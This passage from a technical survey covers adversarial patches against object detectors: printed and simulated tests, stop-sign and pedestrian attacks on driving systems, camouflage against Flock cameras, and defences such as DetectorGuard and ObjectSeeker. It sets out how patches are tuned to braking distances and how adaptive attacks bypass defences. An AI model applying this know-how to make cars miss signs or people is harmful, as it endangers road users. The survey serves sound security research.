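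The patches' effect also depended on the exact view and the colour of the surface. With the natural-looking attack on Faster R-CNN, the detector's confidence in the cup was 0 through one lens but 0.74 when the experimenters took the higher score from the camera's two lenses. In separate tests on the model car, DPatch reduced confidence by a median of 45% from the front but only 6% to 11% at 20 degrees to either side. Projected patches reduced confidence by 100% for a white cup but only 45% for a blue one.

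Outdoors, the projection method cut the detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to 0. It worked less well on a stop sign, where confidence was still 0.39. The method can't follow a moving object, and the projector needs a clear line of sight.

### What rendered benchmarks and printed tests can settle

Rendered benchmarks are better for comparing patches, because every patch can appear in the same scene. Lian and colleagues built PADetBench in a driving simulator for this reason, after noting that photographs in earlier comparisons differed in viewing angle and shadows. The simulator keeps the weather, sun and camera position the same, and the benchmark includes random noise as a control. Using more images also makes the measured success rate more precise. With 50 independent photographs, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, while with 14,000 the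 margin is less than one point.

Testing on more images can't correct an error in how the patch is rendered. REAP doesn't model the printer, so it can't measure how much the printer's colours matter. Simulators have the further problem that their streets and objects are artificial. AdvScene models real places, but Yuan and Zhang limit it to flat patches in mostly static scenes, which excludes a shirt that folds as its wearer walks. They used it to map where patches work in 87 modelled scenes, and found that a patch that succeeded in its original view often failed outside a narrow range of positions. Their tests covered classifiers as well as detectors.

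A printed test includes every step between the printer and the detector, even those nobody has thought to simulate. A single well-controlled success can prove that an attack is possible, and a few failures can expose a fault in a simulation. Printed tests can also change the ranking of methods. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on 540 photographed frames with 30 kinds of patch, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres and under five light levels. PAD, a defence that finds and removes patches, had done well on digital images, but several other defences did better on the photographs because PAD tended to mistake people for patches.

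## Tests on whole driving systems and commercial products

In a driving system, a tracker links the detector's boxes from successive frames into objects, and a planner uses these objects to decide whether the car has to slow down. Braking therefore does not depend on a single frame. Eykholt and colleagues' poster hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 in 72.5% of outdoor frames. Whether a car would have driven past the sign depends on which frames those were and how the tracker handles gaps in detection.

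### From missed frames to a missed sign

Suppose the detector has a 72.5% chance of missing the sign in each frame, independently of the other frames. The chance that it misses the sign in every one of ten frames is 0.725¹⁰, or about 4%. If one detection were enough to stop the car, the attack would fail about 96% of the time.

An average miss rate of 72.5% per frame does not determine how often the detector would miss all ten frames, because real frames are not independent. A patch that works in one frame will usually work in the next, which looks almost the same. If the patch either worked or failed for a whole approach, the detector would miss all ten frames 72.5% of the time. If the patch always worked at long range and always failed close up, the detector would never miss all of ten frames spread over the approach.

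A driving system's tracker can keep an object for several frames after the detector misses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, a 2019 paper on attacking trackers, describes two settings that most trackers share. The hit count H is the number of detections needed before the tracker accepts an object, and the reserved age R is the number of missed frames after which it drops one. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu Apollo, a driving software platform, both counted in consecutive frames.

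A patch can stop a track from starting much more easily than it can end one. If the detector misses the sign in each frame with an independent probability of 72.5%, the chance of four detections in a row within ten frames is only about 3%, so a sign that the car has not yet tracked would usually stay untracked. To remove a sign that the car already tracks, the patch must cause six misses in a row, which happens within ten frames about 31% of the time. A third tracker that Wang and colleagues consider drops a track only after 40 missed frames, or two seconds at 20 frames per second.

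The sign grows in the image as the car approaches. Halving the distance doubles its width, so a detector that misses it at 40 metres may find it easily at 15. The car can avoid a violation as long as it starts tracking the sign while it still has room to brake.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed full-size signs to reproduce Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, Zhao and colleagues' stickers, and FTE, a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues. They filmed the signs from the driving lane, from 45 to 4 metres away, and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges.

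A driving simulator used these rates to randomly delete detections as the car approached the sign, applying the rate measured for each distance. The remaining detections passed through a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers for speed and steering. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line. Each combination had ten runs at 25 mph, ten at 30 mph and ten at 35 mph (40, 48 and 56 km/h).

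| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames missed | Violations at all three speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The attacks mostly worked at distances where missing the sign did not affect braking. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still detected the sign with Zhao and colleagues' stickers in 90.4% of frames, so the car was already tracking it when it had to brake.

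The 71.2% for YOLOv2 is also weak evidence of the stickers' effect, because YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign an average of 66.4% of the time over the same nine ranges. It did not find the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the sign with stickers slightly more often than the one without.

Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. The simulator also treats the frames within each distance range as independent, so at a detection rate of 90.4%, the chance of six misses in a row is less than one in a million. Real misses come in clusters, so long runs of misses would be more common on a road.

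### Optimising for the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then changed how the attacks were trained. Earlier attacks drew the size of the sign evenly from a chosen range, but a car does not see all sizes equally often. If the sign has width L, the camera has focal length f and the distance is D, the sign's width in the image is s = fL / D. For a car at constant speed v and a camera that takes η frames per second, the number of frames per unit of image width is

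η · L · f / (v · s²)

The car records four times as many frames in which the object is about 30 pixels wide as frames in which it is about 60 pixels wide. The new method, SysAdv, matches this distribution by sampling object sizes in proportion to 1/s², where s is the width in pixels.

SysAdv also trains the patch only on sign sizes at which hiding the sign makes a difference. It leaves out signs so close that the car could no longer stop in time, and signs so distant that the detector would miss them anyway. The patch therefore has to work over a narrower range of sizes. In a simulated test of Eykholt and colleagues' method, training on widths of 30 to 100 pixels gave a success rate of 68.3% at 10 to 15 metres, while training on widths of 30 to 416 pixels gave 0%.

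The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line with each change and with both:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | New size distribution | Limited range | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
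| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

(The 10% required an additional penalty on fine texture.) Averaged over the six rows, violations rose from 0% to about 72%. The first row shows that the average share of missed frames predicts violations poorly. The new size distribution raised that share only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations rose from 0% to 90% because the additional misses were at the distances that mattered.

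The original attacks do sometimes cause violations, however. In further tests of FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the original attack still caused no violations. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving platform. The car needs about 20 metres to stop with hard braking and about 36 with gentle braking, so it has to detect the sign much earlier when braking gently. Wang and colleagues give no figures for an unaltered sign with gentle braking, so some of these violations might have occurred without a patch.

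Pedestrians were also at greater risk than the stop-sign results suggest. Xu and colleagues' original T-shirt attack led to a collision in about 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version in about 82%. Wang and colleagues added the shirt patterns to their videos digitally, so these rates do not account for the effectiveness the patterns lose when printed.

The attackers had access to the detector's weights in all of these attacks, and no real car drove itself in the tests. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work on a real driving system. They also suggest that checking the camera against lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, could make such attacks harder.

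Other simulations measure different failures. In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) changed the texture of a stop sign in the CARLA simulator and found that the car braked late, which can be dangerous even if the detector eventually finds the sign. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examines attacks that disturb the estimated distance to the car in front. It tests the system's response rather than the patch itself, because the false values were inserted directly into the network's output, using ranges from earlier studies.

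Attacks that create false objects can also fool the detector without changing how the car drives. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes patterned T-shirts that make a detector report pedestrians as stop signs. In several tests, the detector often made this mistake but the car did not stop.

### Hiding attacks on commercial cars

Commercial traffic sign recognition systems show the driver the signs they have detected, so testers can measure attacks without access to the software. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from leading brands in the United States in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). They used the same three hiding attacks as the 2023 simulation, because each had already worked when printed on a detector other than the one it was made for. They optimised the patterns on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and counted an attack as successful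 if the car did not correctly display the sign.

Some of the commercial systems were much more vulnerable to transferred attacks than research detectors are, but the attacks did not work consistently across car models and types of sign. The earlier success reported for FTE against a commercial system also failed to generalise. Whether an attack works on one car is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work on another.

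The researchers also found that the systems commonly store a detected sign's type and location until the car has finished reacting to it. In one test, they showed a car a stop sign for one second, then hid it and waited for 60 seconds. The systems keep signs longer than a tracker that drops an object after six missed frames, so hiding a sign with a patch has no effect once the car has stored it.

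If a patch never hides a sign during the first half of a car's approach and always hides it during the second, its average success rate over frames is 50%. The attack on the system still fails, because the car has already stored the sign from the first half. This storage helps an attack that makes a false sign appear, since that attack has to succeed only once.

The researchers based a success measure on this idea. They divide the car's approach to the sign into segments. Each segment is the distance the car travels in the shortest time it needs to store a sign. A hiding attack must succeed in every segment. With seven independent segments and a 90% chance of success in each, the whole attack would succeed only 48% of the time.

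The new measure lowered the success rate of published attacks with access to the detector from about 56% to about 7%. For hiding attacks transferred to another detector, the rate was about 13%. One change to an attack had appeared to raise its success rate by more than 20 percentage points, but under the new measure it added only 1. These figures come from a model of how cars remember signs, while the four cars were tested directly.

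The measure could also understate the danger for stop signs, because it requires the sign to stay hidden until the car passes it. A car that first detects a stop sign 5 metres away may be unable to stop. The display shows whether the system recognised the sign, but not whether a car would have braked in time. The researchers told the companies about their findings and did not name the affected models.

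Other tests on commercial products concern errors other than missed objects. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently made a commercial car's recognition system misread them on the road. In their printed test on a pedestrian, Cao and colleagues ran research detectors, not a commercial system, on video from a phone.

Tom's Hardware's *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* describes an umbrella with a printed pattern that affected three commercial person-following drones. The pattern made the drone's tracking box shrink, so the drone flew closer as if its target were moving away. This is strong evidence that printed patterns can influence closed products, but the drones kept tracking their target.

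### Surveillance cameras and patterns on sale

In August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a printed pattern past a Flock camera at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. Flock's cameras identify passing vehicles for police and other customers. According to Swearingen's project, noRecognition, the camera recorded video of the car but did not report a vehicle. The Czech news report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* (Centrum.cz) points out that this was one test on one camera, with no independent audit, raw logs or complete video.

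A test would need to compare the results with those for the same car in its normal paint, because the camera may miss some vehicles anyway. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* mentions that Roseville, California, found that its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Reading a plate is harder than detecting a car, but if the cameras also miss cars in normal paint, a single miss doesn't show that the camouflage caused it.

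Jalopnik also repeats Swearingen's claim that his patterns defeated eleven surveillance algorithms. But Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, an Italian report, says that the published scores come from digital tests, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights. No single pattern worked on all eleven models. The best result on a detector taken from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 tests, or 61.7%, compared with 90% on YOLOv5.

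The artist Simon Weckert sells patterned clothes online. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) reports that YOLO's "person" box disappeared whenever he held one of Weckert's shirts in front of himself. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, but he cannot say whether it works on them because the police do not disclose their software. Letem světem Applem's *Tohle tričko dokáže zmást AI kamery* (2026) reports that in the demonstrations, some people in ordinary clothes have boxes around them, while Weckert sometimes does not.

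These sales are evidence that adversarial patterns have spread beyond research, but not that they protect buyers from surveillance. A limited search of news reports found no documented case of someone using a vanishing patch to evade an operating police camera or cause a crash. This is not evidence that these systems are safe, because the search did not cover military or criminal use, and a successful attack might leave no record. For example, a camera system that fails to detect a car has no database entry for it.

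### What testers cannot see in a closed product

Outside testers usually do not know which model a product uses, so a failed attack may mean that the product is robust, or only that the patch was made for a detector with a different design. They also do not see the detector's confidence scores or its threshold, so they cannot tell an attack that almost succeeded from one that had no effect.

A software update can make a test result out of date without visibly changing the product. Weckert plans a new pattern for each new version of YOLO, and Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret because camera operators could use them to retrain their models. A test report therefore needs to include the date and, if possible, the software version.

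Other sensors and stored information can hide a detector's failure. If a car stops at a patched sign, the camera may have recognised the sign, or the system may have relied on a map or remembered an earlier detection. If the car fails to stop, the patch may be the cause, but the tracker may also have needed more detections, or the planner may have ignored them. Testers can repeat the drive towards the sign, once with the sign unaltered and once with a plain patch on it, to show whether the pattern changes the car's behaviour, even if they cannot tell which part of the system failed.

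## How well defences restore the missed detections

When a patch makes a detector report something false, the output contains a box that a defender can check. For example, *DetectorGuard* proposes using a second network to classify the pixels inside the box and correct a wrong label. A vanishing attack leaves no box on the object, so the output looks the same as it would for an empty street. A defence therefore has to find evidence of the person or the patch in the image, without raising alarms on ordinary images.

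### Training on patched images

Adversarial training adds optimised patches to the training photographs but keeps the correct boxes as annotations, so the detector learns to find objects despite the patches. The detector runs as fast as before, but when REAP tested the method on road signs, it worked less well against large patches than small ones. Saha and colleagues' training, which teaches the detector to rely less on context, addresses only patches placed away from the object, and Yu and colleagues counter that most recent patches sit directly on the person.

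An attacker can respond by optimising a new patch against the retrained detector. Bayer and colleagues repeated this exchange over several rounds in 2026 experiments with YOLOv10. Patches from later rounds did more damage than first-round patches, and detectors from later rounds were more robust than earlier ones. But when a hardened detector was tested on a patch from a still later round, its performance recovered only part of the way to its level with plain grey patches.

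Adversarial training can also be less effective when the attack differs from those used in training. *AdROD* compares its own defence with two adversarially trained detectors. One, AdvTrain-Person, did noticeably worse than the other because it had been trained on a different object class and patch type from those in the test.

### Finding and masking the patch

Other defences leave the detector unchanged. A program first marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, paints over them and passes the edited image to the detector.

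*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares defences that find the patch in different ways. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. SAC uses a network trained to outline patches, while Adyolo and NAPGuard draw boxes around patches as if they were objects. PAD uses a large general-purpose segmentation model and looks for regions whose content does not fit the scene. NutNet and DIFFender use generative networks to find regions that differ statistically from ordinary images.

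The benchmark tested these defences on digital images, with patches optimised using the detectors' weights. The table gives average precision (AP) for people, averaged over the hiding attacks, and the last column gives NutNet's result against the attack it handled worst:

| Detector | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet | NutNet, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 21.7 | 52.1 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 68.7 | 65.0 |
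| YOLOv3 | 28.4 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 81.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 46.0 | 64.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 74.8 |
| YOLOv7 | 65.1 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 63.7 | 59.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.4 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 84.0 | 75.1 |

The best defences restored much of the lost AP on both YOLO and Faster R-CNN. NutNet did best overall across the benchmark's eleven detectors, but on YOLOv7 it left AP slightly lower than with no defence. SAC takes 44 milliseconds per image and NutNet 71, while PAD takes about 30 seconds, which is too slow for a moving car.

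The defences found large patches more reliably than small ones but restored less AP against them, probably because painting over a patch does not bring back what it covered. At best, the detector receives an image of a person behind a plain rectangle. Finding patches accurately is not enough, since NAPGuard located them most precisely but NutNet, whose localisation was only average, reduced the attack success rate the most.

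NAPGuard raised AP from 34% without a defence to 74% against the 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues, but only from 71% to 74% against DM-NAP, which makes natural-looking patches with an image-generating network. The benchmark concludes that natural-looking patches are the hardest to defend against. However, the gain against DM-NAP was small partly because the attack was weak. There was still more to recover, since PAD raised AP to 85% against DM-NAP.

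A defence can also use video to locate the patch. *AdROD* has one version that relies on the detector's uncertainty and another that tracks changes over time. In an outdoor test on Faster R-CNN against SysAdv, the attack optimised for driving distances, the version that tracks changes located patches more precisely and recovered more detections.

### Patches unlike those in the training data

A defence that learns what patches look like may recognise only the kinds it has seen. The benchmark tested this by retraining three defences on a large collection of patches that left out two attacks, the clothing patterns of Wu and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues. The table gives AP for people before and after retraining, with the first row averaged over five attacks that were in the collection:

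| Attack | SAC | Adyolo | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks in the collection | 61.0 → 73.9 | 67.6 → 74.2 | 76.2 → 85.6 |
| Wu and colleagues' pattern | 4.2 → 71.3 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| Xu and colleagues' pattern | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

After retraining, Adyolo did about as well as SAC on familiar patches. On the two unfamiliar patterns, Adyolo recovered less than half of the lost AP, while SAC stayed within 10 points of its result on familiar ones. Retraining produced an average gain of 15.09 points in the benchmark, but that figure depends heavily on SAC's 67-point gain against one pattern. For the five familiar attacks, the average gain was 9.6 points.

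Even the two unfamiliar patterns came from published optimisation methods, and nobody had designed them to get past these defences.

### A protective frame around the image

Yu and colleagues adapted the idea of a patch for defence. Their universal defensive frame is a patterned border that software adds around every image before detection. The border does not alter the photograph itself, and the detector needs no retraining. Because the border is never printed, it also avoids the loss of quality that comes from printing a pattern and photographing it.

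The frame d is optimised much like a patch, but with the opposite aim:

L_def = ‖ f(patched image with frame d) − f(clean image) ‖

Here f stands for all the detector's outputs (class scores, objectness scores and box positions). The loss is zero when the patched image with the frame produces the same output as the clean image without the frame. During training, the program also optimises a patch to hide people despite the current frame. It alternates between optimising the patch and the frame until they reach a balance, and repeats this over many groups of images to obtain one frame for all of them. A wider frame gives a stronger defence.

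Yu and colleagues report that the frame restores detection of people hidden by a patch while preserving detection of people without one. It presumably works as a distant patch does, through the receptive fields of the boxes on the person. If so, its influence should be weakest in the middle of a large image. The frame is also not guaranteed to work. It is trained in competition with patches, which prepares it only for the patches that arise during that training. An attacker who obtains the frame can add it to every training image and optimise a new patch with the frame in place.

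### DetectorGuard: an alarm for unexplained objects

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every possible patch pattern within a stated size. DetectorGuard, the first such defence against vanishing attacks, runs a second network beside the ordinary detector. This network only estimates where in the image there is an object of any kind, without drawing boxes.

Each feature in the second network has a receptive field of 33 × 33 pixels, and neighbouring features are about 8 pixels apart. In a 416 × 416 pixel image, a 32 × 32 pixel patch can therefore affect at most 8 × 8 of the 48 × 48 features. A classifier slides over this feature map and adds up the evidence for each class within a small window, counting negative evidence as zero. The patch can therefore remove the evidence from the features it reaches, but it can't cancel evidence from the others.

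DetectorGuard marks every position where the evidence for some class exceeds a threshold. It then erases the marks inside each box the ordinary detector has drawn. If a large enough cluster of marks remains, something looks like an object but has no box, and DetectorGuard raises an alarm instead of reporting detections. When the ordinary detector draws a box where the second network detects nothing, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so the second network can miss many objects without making normal detection worse.

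To certify an object, the program tries every patch position, sets to zero all the evidence the patch could affect, and checks whether a cluster remains on the object. If one remains for every position, no patch of that size can hide the object without triggering an alarm. The guarantee holds only if the detector finds the object in the clean image and there is only one patch. It ensures either a box on part of the object or an alarm, but not a correct label.

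Certified recall is the share of all objects in a test set for which this proof succeeds. On VOC, with the confidence threshold set so that the detector finds 80% of objects in clean images, DetectorGuard gave these results:

| Detector | Patch far from object | Patch near object | Patch on object | Clean AP, before → after | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4 | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 92.9 → 92.4 | 4.0% of images |
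| Faster R-CNN | 25.7% | 19.4% | 8.0% | 90.0 → 89.6 | 2.9% of images |

The two detectors get nearly the same guarantee because the guarantee comes from the second network. Even a hypothetical detector that makes no mistakes on clean images would reach only 28.6% for distant patches. The defence roughly doubles the time per image on one GPU but adds almost no time on two.

The small drop in AP doesn't reflect the inconvenience of false alarms. At 20 frames per second, a rate of 4% would mean 48 frames with a false alarm every minute, although they would probably come in clusters. Yu and colleagues also object that refusing to make a prediction is not a satisfactory response to an attack. An alarm may be enough if a driver can take over, but an unattended camera still fails to detect the person.

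### ObjectSeeker: detection on half-covered copies

*ObjectSeeker* describes a defence that draws 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side blacked out. It then runs the ordinary detector on all 120 copies and the original, without using alarms or a second network. Any line that doesn't cross the patch has one side with no altered pixels. If enough of the person is on that side, the detector can find them there, whatever the pattern looks like.

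The masked copies may contain dozens of partial boxes on the same person, so the defence then has to merge them. It first discards any box from a masked copy if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. On a clean image, this removes nearly all the boxes from the copies. When a patch makes the detector miss the person in the original image, the boxes from the copies remain. The defence then groups the remaining boxes and replaces each group with one box that encloses all of them.

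An attacker might try to defeat the merging by creating a false box that absorbs the good ones. The proof limits how far this can go. Let m be the area of a box from a clean copy, e the part of it that lies outside the object, and g the area of the object. Any box that absorbs it must cover more than

(0.6 m − e) / g

of the object. If the masked box covers half of a person and nothing else, then m is 0.5 g and e is zero, so the absorbing box must cover more than 30% of the person. If half of the masked box lies outside the person, the figure drops to 5%. Certification succeeds if, for every position of the patch, some clean copy has a box for which this bound is above a chosen limit T.

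ObjectSeeker's main results use T = 0, so a box with the right class label is enough if it covers any part of the object. A "person" box around one hand or the whole image would count. On KITTI, a set of street photographs, ObjectSeeker certified 82.3% of objects against distant patches, although its detector found only 80% of objects in clean images. The certified figure can be higher because only the clean test requires a well-placed box.

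The defence lowers clean AP by about one point, for example from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC with YOLOR, a YOLO variant. Its main drawback is slowness, because it runs the detector 121 times per image. With 10 lines in each direction instead of 30, it took 771 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor and 117 on eight. Halving the image width to 640 pixels reduced this to 40 milliseconds, or 25 images per second, and hardly changed the certified recall for distant patches.

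### Patches on, near and far from the object

The ObjectSeeker experiments also ran DetectorGuard on the same detectors with the same patch, a square that covers 1% of the image. The two-stage detector was Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN. "Far" means a gap of more than 10% of the image's height and width, and "on" means any overlap with the object's box. The table gives certified recall:

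| Dataset and detector | Defence | Far | Near | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Mask R-CNN | DetectorGuard | 31.2% | 23.0% | 10.4% |
| VOC, Mask R-CNN | ObjectSeeker | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, YOLOR | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
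| COCO, Mask R-CNN | DetectorGuard | 11.4% | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| COCO, Mask R-CNN | ObjectSeeker | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

The detectors found 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. The guarantee behind ObjectSeeker's figures also covers the class label, so its lead is slightly larger than the table shows.

Distant patches are much easier to handle because the lines are about 3% of the image apart, so at least one of them falls in a 10% gap between patch and object and leaves the whole object on the clean side. When the patch is on the object, every clean copy cuts off part of the object. For example, if a person fills 30% of the image's width and 80% of its height, with a patch 10% wide and 10% high in the middle, the detector has to recognise the person from at most a third of their body when a vertical line runs beside the patch, or at most 44% when a horizontal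 line runs above it.

Small objects are harder to defend because a patch can cover them entirely, and then no defence could help. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch. Enlarging the patch, up to 10% of the image, steadily lowered certified recall when the patch was on the object but hardly changed it when the patch was near the object or far from it.

Requiring a better box also lowers certified recall most when the patch is on the object. Averaged over all values of T from 0 to 1, certified recall on VOC was 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for near patches and 4.35% for patches on the object. A variant that guarantees a box with an overlap (IoU) above 0.5 works only for far patches, and it certified 48.3% of VOC objects.

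An object is uncertified when the proof fails for it, but there may still be no patch that can hide it. Certification also needs the object's true bounding box, so it measures the defence on annotated photographs. When a camera is in use, the true boxes are unknown, so its operator can't determine which of the people in view the guarantee covers.

### Patterns that leave no clean side

ObjectSeeker's proof requires a masked copy of the image that contains no altered pixels. If a texture fills the scene behind a person, every half-image that contains part of the person also contains part of the texture, so no copy is clean and the guarantee does not apply. *Adversarial Background* could therefore lower YOLOv5s's recall by 35 points with ObjectSeeker active without contradicting the proof. DetectorGuard's proof similarly does not apply, because a texture over the whole scene can affect every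 feature in the second network.

The pattern does not have to fill the picture. Lian and colleagues put a patterned square around model aircraft, so any half of the picture that shows part of the aircraft also shows part of the pattern. Clothes with a pattern all over leave clean pixels only on the head, hands and perhaps legs. Placing a separate patch on each side of the object can have the same effect.

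ObjectSeeker can handle two patches by combining two masks at a time. In a trial with two patches of 0.5% each, 51.7% of VOC objects passed the test for far patches, 24.6% for near patches and 5.1% for patches on the object. These figures are estimates, not complete guarantees, because the trial used 200 images and checked only one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. The number of mask combinations grows quickly with each additional patch.

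### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack optimises the patch against the detector and the defence together. This is the most important test for uncertified defences. Certified ones don't need it, since the proof covers every pattern within its limits. *AdROD* includes two adaptive attacks and runs the finished patches through the complete defended system, which matters because a patch that fools the detector may stop working after the masking step.

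The 2025 benchmark found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, though to different degrees. SAC was easy to bypass. A patch could get past LGS if its optimisation also rewarded smoothness, because a patch can work without the sharp contrasts that LGS detects. PAD remained largely effective, and DIFFender held up better than NutNet.

Zmask flags unusually strong activity inside the detector, and Jedi flags regions with a high density of information. Both resisted attacks designed to evade them, because a patch that avoids these signs also becomes worse at hiding people. But neither defence is very effective even against ordinary attacks. Averaged over all eleven detectors, Zmask raised AP under those attacks from 31% to 57% and Jedi raised it to 59%, compared with 77% for NutNet.

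According to the benchmark, PAD resists attacks because gradients are hard to compute through its large segmentation model, and DIFFender resists them because its generative network is random. Neither obstacle rules out a successful patch. An attacker can estimate gradients from scores alone, as black-box methods do, and can average over random outcomes, as expectation over transformation (EoT) does. PAD takes 30 seconds per image, which would make such a search slow, but an attacker needs to run the search only once for a universal patch.

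In a direct comparison under T-SEA, an attack not adapted to any defence, the certified methods came out behind the best of the others:

| Detector | No defence | DetectorGuard | ObjectSeeker | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 32.2 | 68.5 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 43.7 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 84.7 | 86.1 |

These figures are AP for people with one patch. AP can penalise ObjectSeeker for a box that covers only part of a person, even though such a box satisfies its guarantee. NutNet's lead of 15 to 18 points holds only against an attacker who ignores the defence. An attacker who adapts the patch to the defence could reduce NutNet's AP by an unknown amount, but could not hide any object that ObjectSeeker has certified if the patch stays within the certified size.
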